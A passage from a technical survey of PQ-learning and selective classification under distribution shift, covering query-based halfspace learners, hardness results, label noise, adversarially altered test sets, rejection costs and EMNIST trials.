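For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, each round removes at least 2.5 per cent of the remaining points, so about 120 rounds leave at most 5 per cent of the original points. A round can remove a much larger share when many points lie in a low-dimensional subspace. If 60 per cent of the points lie in one plane and the learner works in that plane, then k = 2, and at least an eighth of those points, or 7.5 per cent of the total, have a margin of at least 0.35.

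The final classifier is a list of these rounds. For a new input, it outputs the label of the first round whose subspace contains the input and whose test accepts it, or ⊥ if there is no such round. To ensure that fresh points from P are also rarely rejected, the proof requires a training sample of order d³/ε², up to logarithmic factors, which is more than a million points in the example. These points can be unlabeled, because the algorithm gets all the labels it needs from queries.

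With δ = 0.05, the constants in the proof give about 9.5 million queries per round, or 1.1 billion in total. A normal approximation suggests that about 20,000 per round, or 2.4 million in total, would be enough, but that is still far too many for human labellers. The total grows roughly as d³.

Far fewer queries can suffice in principle. Hopkins and colleagues used a similar scheme to label every point of a finite set, also repeatedly transforming the unlabelled points and classifying those with a large margin. Their refined version needs only d·log(1/ε) queries, up to logarithmic factors, to learn a halfspace for any single distribution. However, they did not consider a test distribution that differs from the training distribution.

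The guarantee is stronger than PQ-learning requires. With probability at least 1 − δ, the classifier makes no errors on the points it classifies, for every Q at once, and the learner uses no test inputs. Rivest and Sloan proposed this goal in the late 1980s and called it "reliable and probably useful" learning, where "reliable" means free of errors of either kind. Every PQ-learner yields a TDS learner, so halfspaces also have an efficient distribution-free TDS learner with queries.

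### Why the hardness proofs do not apply

Klivans and colleagues say that queries avoid the hardness results, but they do not explain where the proofs fail once queries are allowed. The converse reduction suggests an explanation. Its target is c\*, the best function in C without false positives, and the reduction can use only the fact that c\* is 0 on the negative examples. This is enough to label the training data but not to answer a query about any other point.

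The same reduction works when the inputs are bit strings and the learner may query only strings that have positive probability under P, because c\* is 0 on all of these strings and the reduction can answer every query with 0. An efficient PQ-learner for halfspaces with such restricted queries would therefore still give a PAC learner for DNF formulas. The introduction to the 2026 paper describes the queries as limited to the support of the training distribution, but the formal definition allows any point, and the algorithm needs to query points outside the support.

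### Where the queries fall

A real labeller may be unable to label an arbitrary point in the space. If the coordinates are word counts in a message, a Gaussian query may describe a message that contains one word −3.7 times. If the coordinates are the grey values of a lung scan, a typical query looks like random noise, and a radiologist cannot say whether it is abnormal.

Conjunctions are an extreme case of the problem. Let f be the AND of 40 variables, which equals 1 only on the all-ones string. If the training labels are all 0, queries about bit strings will almost certainly return 0 too. But f is also the halfspace x₁ + … + x₄₀ > 39.5, and far from the origin about half of all points lie on its 1 side. A learner that queries points there can quickly find the normal vector. The conjunction is defined only on bit strings, though, and many different halfspaces agree with it there. Someone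 who knows only the conjunction would have to choose one of these halfspaces and use it to answer every query.

Restricting a learner to queries near the data may greatly increase the number it needs, even when all the points there have meaningful labels. In *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers*, Hopkins, Kane and Lovett (2019) let P be uniform over the unit ball and allowed queries only inside the ball. They proved that a learner that never errs and rejects at most a fraction ε of P needs on the order of (1/ε)^{(d−1)/2} queries.

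If every query returns 1, the boundary may lie outside the ball, in which case every point in the ball has label 1. But for any point outside the convex hull of the queried points (the smallest convex set containing them), some halfspace labels that point 0 and all the queried points 1, so the learner must reject it. The convex hull of m points in the ball leaves out at least a fraction of order m^{−2/(d−1)} of the ball's volume. In ten dimensions, reducing the rejection rate by a factor of ten therefore takes about 32,000 times as many queries.

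The 2026 algorithm avoids this bound by querying points outside the ball. For the same P in ten dimensions, with an exact Forster transform, about 60 per cent of the first round's queries fall outside the ball, and about 7 per cent are more than ten times its radius from the centre. The bound also applies only to learners that never err. A PQ-learner is allowed to be wrong on a small part of Q. With this P, Iterative Chow Filtering needs no queries and runs in polynomial time for any fixed error and rejection rate.

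Comparison queries let the learner ask only about real data. In each query, the learner presents two inputs and asks which has the larger value of w·x. A radiologist, for example, might be able to say which of two scans looks more abnormal. Using labels and comparisons for points drawn from P, Hopkins and colleagues obtained an efficient error-free learner that needs d·log²(1/ε) queries, up to logarithmic factors. This works only if P rarely produces very distant points and does not concentrate near any hyperplane, as is true of all log-concave distributions after a suitable change of coordinates. The result therefore doesn't hold for every P, but Q can still be arbitrary.

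### Queries in testable learning

In *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning*, Lange and Qiao (2025) had proved a negative result about a related model, testable learning. A testable learner works with a single distribution and arbitrary labels. It must output a classifier when the inputs have a stated property, such as being uniform over bit strings, and may otherwise reject the data. Any classifier it outputs must have error within ε of the best in C. They showed that if such a learner uses queries and runs in time t, then C has an agnostic learner for the same input distribution that uses only random examples and runs in time polynomial in t.

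Their proof uses the learner to decide whether a set of examples were labelled by some g in C or purely at random. In the simplest case, where the inputs are uniform and every function in C is 1 on half of them, the proof works as follows.

1. Choose a random function r and answer every query with r.
2. Keep only the examples whose label agrees with r, and set some of them aside for testing.
3. Run the testable learner on the rest.

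If the labels are random, the remaining inputs are still uniform. The learner must then output a classifier, and its error on the test examples will be close to one half. If the labels come from g, the remaining inputs are those where g and r agree. The learner may reject because these inputs are not uniform, or it may output a classifier, which must be accurate because g fits all the remaining labels. Either result distinguishes g from random labels.

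A PQ-learner's guarantee for halfspaces would not apply in this experiment, because a random function is almost never a halfspace. Queries help the learner because all the answers must come from one function in C, so the labels of points far from the data constrain the labels of points near the data. Consistent with this, Lange and Qiao cite a 2009 result of Feldman that queries do not make additional classes efficiently learnable if the labels are arbitrary and the learner must succeed for every distribution.

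Klivans and colleagues say the 2025 result shows that queries do not help in testable learning, which is slightly stronger than what Lange and Qiao proved. Testable learning can be harder than agnostic learning, and queries might still remove that extra difficulty. For monotone functions, whose value never falls when a bit changes from 0 to 1, testable learning under the uniform distribution needs 2^{Ω(d)} random examples, while agnostic learning takes time 2^{Õ(√d)}. Lange and Qiao conjecture that queries give no large speed-up here either.

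### Other classes

For some classes, queries make PQ-learning trivial. To learn a parity, the learner can ask for the labels of the d strings that contain a single 1. Each label shows whether the position of the 1 belongs to the hidden set, so the learner knows f exactly and never has to reject anything.

Klivans and colleagues prove their theorem only for halfspaces. Adding products of coordinates turns polynomial threshold functions of degree 2 into halfspaces, but it does not extend the theorem to them. In the plane, (x₁, x₂) becomes (x₁, x₂, x₁², x₁x₂, x₂²), and the algorithm would ask for the labels of Gaussian points in five dimensions. Some of these points have a negative third coordinate, which x₁² cannot equal. Almost none of the queried points corresponds to a point in the plane, even after rescaling, so the learner cannot get the labels it needs.

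## What the guarantee leaves out: label noise, adaptive adversaries and trials on data

Queries, like random examples, help a PQ-learner only if a single function f in C gives all the labels. But human labellers make mistakes, and even the best rule in a class may fit the data only roughly. PQ-learning also assumes that the test inputs are independent draws from Q. This assumption fails when a spammer studies the filter before writing the next message.

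### Where Slice-and-Dice needs perfect labels

In the earlier threshold example, f is 1 from 0.4 on, P is uniform on [0, 0.3] ∪ [0.7, 1] and Q is uniform on [0, 1]. Suppose that a random 1 per cent of the training labels are wrong. Some points between 0.7 and 1 are then labelled 0, so every threshold below 1 has false positives. A positive reliable learner therefore only has to do as well as the constant 0, and may return it as the first classifier c. When Slice-and-Dice then looks for Q-points to reject, the same mislabelled points rule out every other threshold, so the search may find nothing. In that case the final classifier outputs 0 everywhere, rejects nothing and is wrong on 60 per cent of Q.

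An agnostic learner would find a good c, but the search for doubtful points could still fail. Suppose c is wrong on a tiny part of P where f is 1. If some training points there are mislabeled as 0, f has false positives on the artificial data, so the proof's comparison between the output of the search and f no longer holds.

Probably no efficient PQ-learner for parities can tolerate label noise. Let P and Q both be uniform over bit strings, and let each training label be wrong with probability 0.1. A PQ-learner that tolerated this noise would reject few strings and agree with the true parity on nearly all the others, and so would solve the problem of learning parity with noise. If that problem is hard, the equivalence of reliable learning and PQ-learning does not extend to noisy labels.

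Rejectron can handle random label errors because it uses an ERM. Goldwasser and colleagues allow the probability of a wrong label to vary from input to input, as long as it never exceeds some β < ½. If the VC dimension is v and the usual procedure uses n examples, they need on the order of v·n²/(δ²(1 − 2β)²) additional training examples, up to logarithmic factors. The ERM's output should then disagree with f on about a δ/n fraction of P, so it can probably relabel n other training points without a mistake. For thresholds with n = 38,000, δ = 0.05 and β = 0.1, the formula gives about 900 billion examples.

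### The combined error λ

A more general model drops the assumption that f determines the labels. Training and test examples (x, y) come from two joint distributions, and all we assume is that some function in C fits both fairly well. Let err_train(g) and err_test(g) be the probabilities that g(x) ≠ y in training and in test, and define

λ = min_{g∈C} (err_train(g) + err_test(g)).

If λ is large, the training labels may carry no information about the test labels. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that even when λ is small, a learner cannot in general achieve an error rate of about λ, as it could in agnostic learning without shift. When some function in C has an error rate of at most ν on both distributions, there are still cases where no learner can guarantee that its error rate and its rejection rate are both below √(ν/8). Since λ ≤ 2ν, this limit is at least √λ/4.

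An example shows where the square root comes from. Ten regions each have probability 0.01 under P and 0.1 under Q. C contains the constant 0 and ten functions f₁, …, f₁₀, where f_j is 1 only on region j. All training labels are 0. The test labels are 1 on one region j and 0 on the others. The function f_j is wrong on 1 per cent of the training data and on none of the test data, so λ = 0.01.

The learner sees the same data for every j. If it answers 0 on a region, it is wrong on a tenth of Q when that region is j, and if it answers 1, it is wrong on a tenth of Q when j is any other region. So to guarantee an error rate below 0.1, it must reject all ten regions, which make up a tenth of P. Either the error rate or the rejection rate reaches 0.1, which is √λ.

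The training data contain no sign of this, because the constant 0 fits them perfectly. In general, estimating λ requires labels from the test distribution.

Rejectron comes close to the √λ limit if it gives less weight to the training data. In the ten-region example, its first classifier h is the constant 0, and the default weight rules out every f_j. With a weight of five instead, a function's score is its disagreement with h on the test data minus five times its disagreement with h on the training data. Each f_j then scores 0.1 − 5·0.01 = 0.05. This is above a stopping threshold of 0.04, so with that threshold Rejectron rejects all ten regions, one after another.

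*Learning When to Stop* uses a similar penalty in imitation learning when no policy in the class exactly matches the expert's behaviour. It also proves that experts who act partly at random are harder to imitate. Even for a single decision, the learner needs on the order of 1/ε³ labelled examples, whereas 1/ε² is enough for deterministic experts, up to logarithmic factors.

### Noise and the rejection rate

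When the training distribution is known, efficient learners can make fewer errors by rejecting more inputs. With a permitted rejection rate of η on P, the polynomial method of *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* has an error rate of O(λ/η) + ε. For λ = 0.01 and η = 0.1, the first term is of order 0.1. If λ is known, choosing η = √λ makes both rates of order √λ, which is the best possible order in general.

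The hidden constant is large. The outlier filter allows the average of a squared polynomial to be up to 400/η times as large under Q as under P. For η = 0.1 this factor is 4,000, so with λ = 0.01 the proven bound exceeds 1 and gives no information.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues removed this constant and separated noise in the training labels from noise in the test labels. Take a function g in C with combined error λ and, if there are several, one with the smallest training error. Let λ_train and λ_test be its two error rates, and let opt_train be the smallest training error of any function in C. Iterative Chow Filtering then gives an error rate of at most

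λ_test + (λ_train + opt_train)/η + ε.

If the learner keeps a test point and misclassifies it, either g is also wrong there or the classifier disagrees with g. The first case has probability at most λ_test. On the training distribution, the classifier and g disagree with probability at most λ_train + opt_train, up to a small error, and the filter allows this probability to grow by a factor of about 1/η on the test points it keeps. The error bound therefore includes the test label noise once but multiplies the training label noise by 1/η or more.

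The table gives the bound for λ = 0.01 and η = 0.1, leaving out ε. The ranges arise because opt_train can be anything from 0 to λ_train.

| Where g makes its errors | λ_train | λ_test | Bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the test data | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Equally in both | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.055 to 0.105 |
| Only in the training data | 0.01 | 0 | 0.10 to 0.20 |

In the ten-region example, all the errors are in the training data and opt_train = 0, so the bound is 0.10, and no learner can improve on it in that example. Chandrasekaran and colleagues leave open whether other cases allow better bounds, even for algorithms with unlimited running time.

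### Test points chosen by an adversary

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a guarantee against an adversary who sees the data. With perfect labels again, events happen in this order:

1. The learner fits a classifier h to n labelled examples from P.
2. Nature draws n genuine test points from P.
3. The adversary, who knows f, h, all the data and the learner's code, replaces as many test points as he likes with any others.
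4. The learner sees the altered test set, without labels, and decides which points to reject.

With probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron makes errors on at most a fraction ε\* of the altered test set and rejects at most a fraction ε\* of the genuine points, whatever the adversary does. Here

ε\* = √((2v/n)·log₂(2n)) + (1/n)·log₂(1/δ).

For thresholds with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, ε\* is about 0.054. If the adversary replaces 2,000 points, Rejectron therefore misclassifies at most about 540 points and rejects at most about 540 of the 8,000 remaining genuine points.

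The earlier argument for Rejectron's error bound holds for any test set. To bound the rejections of genuine test points, the proof considers every rejection rule Rejectron could produce. With high probability, none of these rules keeps all n training points but rejects many of the genuine points, since both samples come from P. The adversary can influence which rule Rejectron outputs, but this bound covers all the possible rules.

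The guarantee assumes that the adversary commits to the test points before the learner chooses what to reject. Once the rejection rule is public, an adversary can look for a single point that the classifier accepts but mislabels, and send thousands of copies of it. An operator would therefore have to choose new rejections for each batch of messages, for instance once a day. Goldwasser and colleagues note that even intervals on the line are impossible to learn in models where the points arrive one at a time and the learner must respond immediately.

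Kalai and Kanade define PQ-learning with independent draws from Q, so their theorem does not cover this adversary. It still gives some protection, because Q can be the uniform distribution over any fixed list of points, including one an adversary wrote. If the learner draws its labelled examples after the list is fixed, or the adversary knows nothing about them, any PQ-learner makes errors on at most an ε fraction of the list. The learner also rejects few fresh points from P, but this does not limit how many genuine points in the altered batch it rejects. An operator who relies on Slice-and-Dice should therefore keep some labelled data secret until the test set is fixed.

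When the training distribution is known and the labels are perfect, *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* extends its efficient results to altered test sets. Its outlier filter works on any list of points, including one an adversary chose. The labelled sample is still fresh, so the adversary's choices cannot depend on it.

The span-based learner for parities, the wedge method for Gaussian inputs and the halfspace learner with queries need no secrecy. They ignore the test inputs and, with high probability, misclassify no point, so the adversary gains nothing from seeing the training data or even the finished classifier.

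An adversary may also tamper with the training data. If the adversary adds correctly labeled examples, f still fits them all, so Rejectron's guarantee still holds as long as Rejectron gives the training data more weight. But wrongly labeled examples bring back the noise problem.

### A fixed price for each rejection

PQ-learning limits errors on Q and rejections on P separately. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, instead add up costs on the test data. An error costs 1 and a rejection costs α, which could be the price of asking a human. For a class of VC dimension v and n examples each from P and Q, their method has an expected average cost of at most

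α·TV(P, Q) + 2v·log₂(3n)/n.

If P = Q, only the second term remains, and it has the same form as in ordinary PAC learning. For thresholds with n = 10,000, it is about 0.003. The new method avoids the lower bound of order √(v/n) for PQ-learning because it does not have to limit rejections on P separately.

The method starts with a classifier h that fits the training data. Any function in C that also fits the data could be the true f. The method then chooses a rejection probability for each test point to minimize the worst-case loss over these functions.

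To see why the bound holds, suppose we knew P and Q. We could reject x with probability 1 − P(x)/Q(x) wherever Q(x) > P(x), and never elsewhere. This would reject a fraction TV(P, Q) of the points from Q on average, and each point would be kept no more often than it occurs under P. Any function that fits the training data probably disagrees with h on only a small part of P, so it would disagree with h on few of the points we kept. The method optimizes over all rejection probabilities, including these, so its worst-case loss is at least as low, even without access to P or Q.

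Kalai and Kanade also prove a finer bound for any k ≥ 1, in which the rejection cost depends only on the amount by which Q(x) exceeds k·P(x), but the second term is k times as large. In the mushroom example, TV(P, Q) = 0.91, so with α = 0.1 the first bound is at least 0.091. With k = 10, Q(x) exceeds k·P(x) only for the new species, and the rejection cost falls to 0.01. The finer bound approaches 0.01 with enough data.

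The guarantee also covers test sets that an adversary has altered. If the adversary replaces 2,000 of 10,000 test points, the total cost for learning thresholds with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 is at most about 233. Someone who knew which points were replaced and rejected only those would have a total cost of 200.

For classification, the method needs an ERM to find the worst function for given rejection probabilities, so it has the same computational limits as Rejectron. It is also slow on new inputs, because it must add each one to the test set and rerun the whole optimization.

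Linear regression, however, needs no oracle. The labels are numbers between −1 and 1 whose average for a given x is w·x, so individual labels may be noisy. A prediction's error is its squared distance from w·x. The hard step is finding the linear function that differs most from h on the test points while fitting the training data. This problem is not convex, but a known algorithm solves it in polynomial time. The expected loss is at most α·TV(P, Q) plus a term of order (log n)/√n, for any P and Q.

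Penalizing each rejection or limiting the rejection rate does not control who gets rejected. If a group makes up 1 per cent of P, a classifier with a rejection rate of 0.01 could reject every member. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using PQ-learning for tasks such as guessing gender from photographs of faces, where commercial systems had been very inaccurate for dark-skinned people. They recommend collecting more diverse training data, or not using machine learning at all.

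### Trials on data

No one has a proven reliable learner for photographs or medical scans, so running Slice-and-Dice on them requires a substitute. A practitioner could train an ordinary classifier with a heavier penalty for false positives, or train it as usual but have it output 1 only when its score is very high. Neither option has a proof, since a neural network may reject nothing more simply because its training went badly.

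Kalai and Kanade report no experiments with Slice-and-Dice. In 2020, Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified form of their method on EMNIST, a public collection of handwritten characters. The training set contained 7,000 images of each of eight lower-case letters. There were two test sets of 48,000 images each, and half the images in each set were new images of lower-case letters from the same source.

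The other half of one test set was capital letters. For the other half of the second set, the experimenters imitated a spammer by taking one misclassified image of each letter and making 3,000 copies of it, each with a single pixel changed by at most 4 of 256 grey levels.

They trained one model to recognize the letters and another to tell training images from test images, and rejected images that the second model scored as likely test images. They tried random forests, which had an error rate of 3.6 per cent on ordinary lower-case letters, and neural networks, which had an error rate of 1.3 per cent. On both test sets, some score threshold gave few rejections on P and few errors on Q. However, choosing the best threshold requires test labels. Without them, a user can measure only how many images each threshold rejects.

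For comparison, they ran SelectiveNet, a 2019 neural network that learns when to abstain from the training data alone.

| Images | Rejected by SelectiveNet | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-case letters (P) | 21.08% | 0.02% |
| With capitals | 45.89% | 0.81% |
| With repeated mistakes | 24.04% | 76.78% |

SelectiveNet did very well on the capitals but failed on the repeated mistakes, because a method that ignores the test data cannot detect that an image is repeated. However, the error rate of 76.78 per cent does not fit the described test set. Only half of the images were copies, so copies could make up at most 66 per cent of the images SelectiveNet kept, and it made almost no errors on ordinary letters.

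The attack was also fairly easy to detect, because all 24,000 altered images were near-copies of eight originals. A spammer with thousands of different misclassified images would leave less obvious clusters. Goldwasser and colleagues call the trial a proof of concept and say it is less realistic than tests on explicit images or medical scans would be.

*Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, 2023) added a trial on handwritten digits. The task was to tell even digits from odd ones, with training images of 0 to 5 and test images of 0 to 9. This is closer to the theory because there are only two labels and four of the digits never appear in the training data.

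*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) names Rejectron as its primary motivation but aims instead to detect whether a shift is harmful. Like a TDS learner, such a test makes one decision about a whole sample.
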